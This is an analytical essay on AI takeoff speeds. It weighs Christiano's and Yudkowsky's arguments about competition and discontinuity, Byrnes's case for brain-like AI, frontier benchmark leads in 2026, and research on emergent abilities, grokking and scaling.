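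Christiano's 2018 essay argues that full automation won't remove a sharp bottleneck, because by the time people drop out of a process altogether, they will have been improving its output only modestly. The table can illustrate this. Suppose AI is a thousand times as fast as people, and people still do the last 1% of the work, choosing what to investigate. Letting AI choose would make research eleven times faster. Even if its poorer choices halved the value of each project, total output would rise by a factor of five and a half. Developers would therefore let AI take over as soon as its choices were about an eleventh as good as a person's. The switch itself would barely raise output, which would then rise as AI's choices improved.

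Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result for automation in general. When automation is continuous, firms switch a task from labour to capital when the two cost the same, so the switch adds no productivity. But if AI's choices went from worthless to excellent in one release, developers would get the whole elevenfold gain at once. Some work is also worth nothing unless it is good. For example, a bad decision at the start of a long training run can waste the entire run.

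There is probably a lot of room for intermediate systems. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. In his model, AI automates more and more of the work along the way.

### A missing idea

Developers can see that a system is bad at a skill such as planning and measure its progress, but they can't measure progress towards an idea nobody has had. Writers on AI sometimes call such an idea the *secret sauce*, meaning a single algorithm that separates general intelligence from everything weaker. A system built on it might use little from earlier AI.

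In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares and Yudkowsky say the main disagreement is whether early AGI will improve mostly because existing systems progress along their curves or because new systems appear on much steeper ones. Grace replied that she cares only about discontinuities between one system and the next, so a sudden improvement while a single system is being trained would matter to her only if the finished system was much better than its predecessor.

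AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence might be simple enough to discover in one or a few steps. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and the kind of thinking that Go requires might be enough for many other intellectual tasks. Deep learning may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment, in which case the big discovery has already been made. Grace's main objection was that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare, so simplicity can't often produce them. Christiano made a similar point in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, saying that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work, and that this pattern is very strong in big industries such as machine learning.

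### Byrnes's case for a leap without warning

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives the most detailed recent argument for a missing idea. ("Foom" is slang for AI rapidly going from unimpressive to superintelligent.) Byrnes doesn't think large language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects that a different kind of AI will, based on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found.

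His evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Like Soares, he points out that people mastered new fields without a new brain design for each. An AI that worked this way could learn a new job without engineers or other AIs preparing special training for it.

Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one consumer gaming chip, or a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. He also thinks that getting from the point where the new approach looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. That research would take between zero and two years, and a single training run might take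 the system all the way. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

The low estimate depends on a difference between brain-like AI and language models. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive. Whatever it needed to reach human understanding would then take it further with little extra research. Byrnes adds that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must name something that would let the new AI impress people but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything that would.

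A long reply posted under the essay suggests that the answer is efficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain, and improving the algorithm would take a while. Someone with a large data centre could therefore automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The reply also points out that something with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers took many years to build them.

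The same reply questions the AlphaZero comparison. It estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go skill for each tenfold increase in compute. On that basis, going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, the reply puts the gain at about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement (about five and a half standard deviations) would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. These figures are rough, but they show that passing through the human range can take a lot of compute even for a system that learns from scratch.

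Other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that developers might add the missing part to a language model, which would make the new approach continuous with the old one. One doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple enough to discover all at once. Another complained that Byrnes supports his most controversial claims only with intuition, a criticism that seems fair for the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. The brain is evidence that a more efficient learning algorithm exists, but not of how much work it would take to turn a poor version into a good one.

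Byrnes also argued that imitation can't take AI beyond existing human knowledge. That argument looks weaker now, at least in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Developers can train models on mathematics by checking their answers, so the models don't have to rely on imitation alone. But success in mathematics doesn't settle Byrnes's own test, which was whether AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

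Even if Byrnes is right about the research, a jump on the usual graphs would depend on what developers release. Suppose the best language models gain 15 points a year on some index and the new kind of AI gains 60. While the new AI is behind, it has no effect on the frontier. If its developers release every version, the frontier's slope changes from 15 to 60 on the day it overtakes, which is a trend break. If they release nothing until a year after that day, the new system appears 45 points above the best language model, a jump equal to three years of progress at the language models' rate. Byrnes expects little or no deployment before superintelligence, so his scenario would produce a jump.

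### What today's AI may be missing

One candidate is continual learning, the ability to retain what a system learns from experience after training. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his show with language models, and that this had made him expect transformative AI to take longer. He thought the models lacked fundamental capabilities that ordinary work requires. In November 2026, he still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But he expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI can get very good at AI research before it learns the way people do, and can then help researchers find what is missing.

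Continual learning could plausibly cause a leap because a system that learned on the job could pick up many of the other skills it lacked. Such a system would also be harder to test. Byrnes notes that it might fail to understand something during an evaluation and figure it out later. However, one commenter hoped that systems would be bad at continual learning at first, so people could watch the ability develop.

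Sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data, is closely related. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of an image model that needs 1,000 photos of bananas to classify them with 91% accuracy, while a person needs a few at most. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed vastly more data. This comparison overstates the gap because the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, but the gap is still enormous.

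Davidson told Transformer that closing this gap will probably require new paradigms, but he expects automated research to find them quickly, since human learning proves it's possible. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagrees. He argues that much of what an AI researcher needs to know is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run, and that a more efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, gathering enough recordings to begin would take months, and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

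Reed also doubts AI's research judgement, or "taste", which includes knowing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. He suspects that even a very good automated researcher will be worse at inventing new paradigms than at other work. Patel answers that AI research has many checkable measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel's examples show that good measures exist for some goals, but not that AI can invent new ones.

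AI may also make up for poor judgement with persistence. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports Patel's view that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a useful experiment three times in ten and an AI picks one three times in a hundred. The AI can get the same number of successes by running ten times as many experiments. This is easy when each experiment takes minutes on one chip, but much harder when each takes weeks on a large cluster.

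People who follow the field closely expect these gaps to close soon, though they disagree about when. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at at least 60%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Noahpinion summarises the sceptical case, including Ramez Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. None of these claims shows whether the last gaps will close gradually or all at once.

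### What a leap would require

As with self-improvement, a leap in research speed produces a jump in capability only if the gains build up before the next release. Suppose capability advances in proportion to research speed, and the next system appears three months after full automation. If AI is a thousand times as fast as people, those months bring as much progress as 2.75 years at the previous rate, a jump of two and a half years. If AI is ten times as fast, the jump is about eight days. Diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power would shrink both jumps.

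A leap also requires the missing skill to improve a great deal from one system to the next, and people or extra experiments to be poor substitutes for it until then. If AI's research judgement instead rises from an eleventh of the human level to the full human level over five releases, developers can hand over the work to AI at the start and get the gains in five steps.

For a missing idea to produce a jump, early versions must be too weak to be worth using, even with large data centres and language models to help. A small amount of further work must then make them better than every other system. If that work takes thirty person-years, a team of a hundred could do it in a few months, and could plausibly finish before releasing anything. If it takes thousands of person-years, developers will have far more opportunity, and probably more financial pressure, to release weaker versions along the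 way.

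## Do competition and investment keep progress smooth?

The main argument for continuous progress is economic. If AI will be enormously valuable once it works very well, a somewhat worse version should be valuable too, and somebody will build it first for the profit. Christiano made this argument in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) and defended it in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revived some of Hanson's 2008 arguments and added new ones. The essay does not rely on Hanson's expectation that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains.

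### The argument step by step

Suppose somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because whoever did so would have had six months of absurd profits. By the same reasoning, he argues, anyone who could buy a decisive military advantage could have spent less, earlier, on a fairly large one.

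Large, visible gains therefore attract investment early, and that investment uses up the easy gains. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He agreed that a single trick will often make an individual AI project start working, but he didn't expect this at the leading projects, which have already found the easy tricks. So by the time AI approaches the human level, no one project should find a large improvement that all the others have missed.

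The size of any jump also depends on when people build the first version. If they build it before the technology matters much, there is plenty of room for gradual improvement. Christiano's example was Codex, OpenAI's 2021 system for writing code. He thought it was almost useless at first but would gradually become more valuable as OpenAI and others improved it.

An example shows how competition closes a profitable gap. Suppose an AI system costs $800 million to build and earns $4.8 billion in its first six months. A developer who starts six months earlier can build only a weaker version, which costs half as much and earns a quarter as much. Each earlier version likewise costs half as much and earns a quarter as much as the one after it.

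| Months before the full system | Cost ($ million) | Income over six months ($ million) | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| 12 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 0 | 800 | 4,800 | 4,000 |

Companies skip the version that loses money but build the next two, so income from AI goes from $300 million to $1.2 billion to $4.8 billion, instead of from nothing to $4.8 billion in one step. The $800 million profit on the $1.2 billion version also attracts rivals. If two companies build it and split the market, each makes a profit of $200 million. If three do, each takes in $400 million and breaks even.

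### The comparison with efficient markets

Christiano's argument treats an easy improvement to AI like a bargain in an efficient financial market. Economists reason that whoever notices a bargain first will buy until the price rises, so prices already reflect what investors know and nobody can count on finding a bargain.

The comparison holds only if enough rivals have the skill and money to build the technology and can tell roughly what it will be worth before they build it. They must also be able to invest smaller amounts and still get something useful. When an idea helps one developer, the others must be able to get it too, either through a leak or by finding it themselves.

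Changing the example shows why these conditions matter. If developers think the $400 million version has only a one-in-five chance of working, its expected income is $240 million and none of them will build it. The same thing happens if half the money buys a system that earns nothing. If leaks let rivals copy a product cheaply after only one month, the first developer will earn $200 million while it has the market to itself, half of what it spent, and may decide not to go first.

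Share prices can jump even in an efficient market, because competition among investors makes prices adjust at once to unexpected news. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a similar point in a later conversation with Christiano, saying that investors in a perfectly efficient market could still be surprised by undiscovered facts of physics. Competition pushes people to make foreseeable improvements early, but it does much less to prevent a jump caused by a discovery that nobody expected. Christiano agreed that market efficiency alone couldn't rule out AGI arriving from nowhere within three years.

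### Neglected opportunities and private insights

Yudkowsky replied that people leave large opportunities untouched all the time. Before Covid-19, for example, nobody had built spare factories for mRNA vaccines, even though fast vaccines would be immensely valuable in a pandemic. Yudkowsky said Christiano's argument depends on investors funding every profitable line of research as soon as anybody can see it, and he did not think they do.

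Vaccines are a poor guide to AI, however, because governments limit what manufacturers can charge in an emergency, which removes much of the reward for preparing. AI developers can expect to keep far more of what they earn. Yudkowsky's point about private insights is harder to answer. He borrowed it from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses the word "secrets" for important things that people could find out but few know. If the route to AGI includes a secret, one group could spend a billion dollars on it before anybody else has spent a hundred million, while other companies might be spending a trillion on a similar approach. Yudkowsky thinks technology usually advances this way, with the popular forecast slightly wrong and somebody succeeding with a slightly different approach.

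One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Wright brothers, who concentrated on stability and built a wind tunnel. They spent very little compared with the total spent on better ways to travel. The first reactor and the first atomic bomb likewise came from one unusual area of military research. When the London company DeepMind built the Go program AlphaGo, many firms were investing billions in better software, but Yudkowsky says that no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's special chips was trying to build a similar system. The total spent on a field therefore doesn't show whether two groups are working on the same thing.

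He also denied that a technology with most of the ideas gets a comparable share of the results. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions, and no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. The aeroplane and the bomb are extreme cases, since an aeroplane that can't quite leave the ground and a bomb that can't sustain a chain reaction are useless. The $400 million version in the example above would likewise have earned nothing, so nobody would have had a commercial reason to build it.

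Regulation could have the same effect on AI. Yudkowsky argued that modern economies reject small improvements and reward only inventions clever enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin did. Laws that keep weaker AI out of medicine, housing and transport could eliminate the early profits in Christiano's argument.

Yudkowsky conceded that AGI might come from continuing current approaches in a crowded field where many companies add small innovations. He said he would discuss that case but objected to treating it as the default.

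### Christiano's answers

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano's general answer to the examples of the aeroplane and the bomb was that large surprises come where people have invested little. He did not discuss each example separately. In a later conversation, he reduced his view to two regularities, that doing anything generally takes a lot of work and that bigger returns generally attract more people. He was a little less confident of the second. The Wright brothers fit this view fairly well, because few people were working on powered flight and there was little money to be made from being first.

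The atomic bomb is harder to explain this way, since it had obvious military value and governments spent heavily on it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the later conversation, argued that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, so people had reason to expect a jump even before they could calculate its size. He saw nothing comparable in AI. One reader had used AI Impacts' catalogue to estimate that about 24% of technologies show a discontinuity. Shah thought the figure for AI around the human level should be much lower, perhaps 5%, partly because researchers had been working on AI for sixty years and had probably found the easy improvements. But Shah was assuming that general intelligence needs no new principle, and Yudkowsky thinks it does.

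Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden progress to how little people had previously invested in Go programs. Individual programmers had written the best ones until a large laboratory took over, and he estimated that the resulting jump was equal to only a few years of progress. He expected no similar jump to superhuman AI, because by then companies would have invested trillions of dollars in AI research, compared with about $10 billion a year in 2021. He thought research rarely produces something worth far more than it cost, although a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success.

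Christiano also asked for precedents. He said that if a strange prototype could go straight from useless to world-changing, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky replied that bureaucracy would limit revenue even if the capability existed. Christiano called this his main update from the conversation. The reply also makes the disagreement harder to settle, because steady revenue growth no longer counts against Yudkowsky's view.

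Christiano acknowledged that a new competitor making faster progress could still produce a jump. But he was betting that the newcomer would release its system while it was still slightly worse than the leader's. Byrnes expects the opposite for brain-like AI.

Christiano named three circumstances in which he would expect a jump or move towards Yudkowsky's view. If developers refused to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds, he thought a hard takeoff very likely. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. And if AI transformed everything by 2025, before trillions of dollars had been invested, the assumptions behind his argument would have been false.

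Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on the chipmaker Nvidia, which by Christiano's own account was selling its processors at a tenfold markup, a gap that competition should have closed. Christiano replied that the lead had not been worth much while Nvidia sold few chips for AI, and predicted that the markup would shrink. But he admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder, and that acting on this view had already earned him less than buying Nvidia would have. Over the previous year, the other chip companies he had bought rose 50%, while Nvidia rose 70%. Rivals can evidently take years to close even an obvious gap, at least when they must design and manufacture hardware.

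### How close are the rivals?

If competition keeps any one developer from getting far ahead, leads at the frontier should be short and narrow. Epoch AI measured how long each model had the highest score on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that new leaders now appear more often but improve on their predecessors by less.

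These figures are for individual models, though, and one company can lead for much longer than seven weeks. OpenAI's new models often took the lead from its own older ones. Its o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days. According to the scores published with the analysis, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

The leading developer was not far ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day that scored within 0.3 points of each other, and in June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically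 significant increases.

The steps between leaders were also small. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose from 150 to about 161, a pace of 16 points a year. The largest step was 3.4 points, and it came 49 days after the previous leader's release. At that pace, a gain of this size would have taken 78 days, so it came about a month early.

A larger step came in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 just behind on 166. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and noted that this was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The October leaders were already above 166, so the step was less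 than 8 points, or less than half a year's progress at 16 points a year. Those leaders had appeared in September, so about two months of progress was expected by November, and the jump beyond that could be as large as about four months.

Part of that may come from changes in the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of estimating the scores. Fable 5.1 had scored 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), two points less than in October.

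No company was ahead at everything. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking report from a Chinese technology site, gives results for 16–22 November from Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Google's best model scored 1527, Meta's 1511 and Anthropic's 1506. The 21-point gap between Google and Anthropic means that people would prefer Google's model about 53% of the time. Fable 5.2 was only seventh, despite its record on the ECI.

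### Do the other conditions hold?

Open-weight models give some evidence about how quickly ideas spread. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from three months in an October 2025 analysis. The lag may be longer, because they also put the average gap at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimated the lag at six to seven months.

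Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, although Bogaart and colleagues report that only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States. Evidently, rivals can soon use a method that works at one company, even with much less hardware. Competitors also took only months to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning models. But reproducing a method is easier than discovering it. A lag of several months after release shows how long a lead lasts once others have seen the product, but it is weak evidence of what a company could do with an idea it kept secret.

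Investment has reached the scale that Christiano expected. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies will exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues found that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth is very fast, but a company already spending all the cash from its operations can't easily multiply its budget tenfold. This removes one source of jumps in progress, a sudden surge of spending on an approach after someone discovers that it works.

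Competition and investment don't remove the danger that everyone is overlooking the same approach. Most of the money goes into larger and better versions of similar systems, and a neglected approach that needed little hardware would barely show up in investment totals. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be such an approach if he is right that it needs about one consumer chip.

The condition that there are many able rivals holds least well. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of its index and Meta third among laboratories. Google has since caught up, at least on some measures. That still leaves only a few leading companies, and a secret tends to last longer when fewer rivals might find it. If each of four rivals has a 30% chance of finding it within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is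 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With ten rivals, it is 97%. When rivals hire from the same small group of researchers and share the same beliefs about what will work, their chances are not independent, and the secret will probably last longer.

### How rivals can accelerate together

Close competition limits how far one company can get ahead, but not how fast they all improve. Suppose several companies take turns at the top of the ECI, with a new leader every seven weeks, and the best score rises by 15 points a year. Each new leader will beat the last by about 2 points. If a new technique then spreads to all of them and doubles the rate at which the best score rises, each new leader will beat the last by about 4 points. Each lead will still last seven weeks, even though the best score has broken from its earlier trend.

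If the companies also release models twice as often, each step will go back to 2 points and each lead will last only three and a half weeks. Progress will be twice as fast as before, even though the steps are no larger and the race looks closer. Short leads are therefore good evidence that no company has pulled far ahead of its rivals, but they don't show that the field as a whole is keeping to its old pace.

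The companies may well speed up at the same time, because they buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same published research and hire one another's staff. If AI becomes much better at AI research, several of them will probably have such a system within months of each other. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that declined to use such a system would fall behind.

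## Do language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

Steady investment produces steady progress only if models improve steadily as they grow. Scaling laws describe a smooth fall in *loss*, a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In the early 2020s, though, some abilities seemed to appear without warning. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it.

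### Tasks that stay at chance and then take off

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. One was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their scores rose sharply only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

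Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After seeing one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google then scaled its PaLM model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using about eight times as much compute, and the larger model beat chance without those design changes.

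The graphs probably exaggerate how sudden these gains were. The GPT-3 model that first managed four- and five-digit addition used about 13 times as much compute as the one that first managed three-digit addition, so even a gradual improvement between them would look like a single step. The scale at which an ability appears also varies. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models had not, perhaps because it had better training data.

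### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and it earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the model solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 11% when *p* is 0.80, 60% when it is 0.95 and 90% when it is 0.99. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, therefore makes the model solve more than eight times as many problems.

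The same arithmetic connects scaling laws to test scores. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right one, so *p* = e^(−loss). For an answer of *n* tokens,

chance of a fully correct answer = *p*ⁿ = e^(−*n* × loss)

Suppose the loss per token is 1 for a small model and halves with each tenfold increase in size. On ten-token answers, the results would be:

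| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second smallest would score zero about half the time. Anyone who saw only those scores might think the ability appeared suddenly in the third model.

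Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only perfect answers, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance would predict.

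They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of emergence. Two methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the LaMDA models' multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities instead of marking its top choice right or wrong, the sudden gains disappeared. They also created emergence on purpose in small image networks. As the networks grew, their error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

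This explains many of the reported cases, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a user who needs the whole answer does see the ability arrive quickly. The reply mainly shows that the rise was predictable, because somebody who had measured accuracy on single digits could have forecast it. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to models that always pick their top-ranked token or choose among the top few, and again derives an S-shaped curve from smooth improvement on each token.

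Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that many emergent tasks only require classification, so a lack of credit for partly correct answers can't be the whole explanation.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have any. Schaeffer sounded more confident when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

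### Thresholds in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them throughout training on 12 English and Chinese datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. This threshold remained when the researchers changed the scoring.

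Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and when they used the Brier score, where lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold, but they didn't beat 0.75 until the loss fell below 2.2. A falling Brier score doesn't prove that a model is learning the subject, because the model may only be growing less confident in its wrong guesses. This somewhat weakens the LaMDA result.

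In Du and colleagues' data, scores stay flat until the threshold and then rise gradually, so the threshold is a trend break rather than a jump. Nobody can use the threshold loss of 2.2 to predict when the next threshold will come, either. Loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not have any new thresholds.

Some of the effect may come from models learning the answer format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) discusses MMLU, one of the sets of exam questions that Du and colleagues used. To do well on it, a model must know the subjects and answer in the required format, and earlier research suggests that learning the format causes the sudden rise. This would be a small example of one missing skill holding back the rest. The word problems aren't multiple choice, but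 they take several steps and only the final answer is scored, so Schaeffer's arithmetic could apply to them. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the exam questions, not on the word problems.

### Sudden changes during training

Abrupt learning also happens within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificial datasets. Some networks fitted their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones until long afterwards, when their accuracy rose to perfect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced this delay, known as grokking, with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial data like the original data. They traced it to a difference in how errors on training examples and new examples depend on the size of the network's parameters. Grokking therefore depends on how researchers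 set up the training.

Language models go through a comparable change. Their attention heads are components that select which earlier tokens to use. An *induction head* finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short window in training when these heads form and models get better at using earlier text. No change in the training settings explained the timing, and some small models went through the same change on different data. Averaging the loss over billions of tokens hides that predictions improve where a text repeats itself and get worse where it departs from its earlier pattern.

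An abrupt change can still come at a predictable time. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

Grace's standard compares finished systems, so an abrupt gain during training counts as a discontinuity only if the previous system finished training without making that gain.

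### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of how loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call *quanta*. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and larger models learn more of them, starting with those that come up most often.

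Suppose the *k*-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ *k*², and that lacking it adds that much to the loss. A model with the first *n* skills then has

remaining loss = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)² + 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)² + … ≈ 1 ÷ *n*

A model with ten times as many skills has about a tenth of the remaining loss, so loss falls smoothly as a model gains skills. The 101st skill reduces the remaining loss by only about 1%, but the model goes from failing to succeeding at a task that depends on that skill.

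Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on toy datasets and found tentative signs that skills in real language models roughly follow the frequencies the theory requires. Later findings are mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls as models grow but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with longer training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the idea of separate subtasks but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel, so overall improvement would be smooth because improvement on each subtask is smooth.

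*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to a shortage of text. Training on the same text again doesn't create new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much fresh text there is. If this is right, making models bigger won't keep producing new abilities unless developers also find new data.

### The role of chance

Most scaling graphs show only one training run at each size. Each run starts from random parameters, set by a number called a seed. Zhao and colleagues studied how much the seed matters by training small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful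 runs rose fairly gradually.

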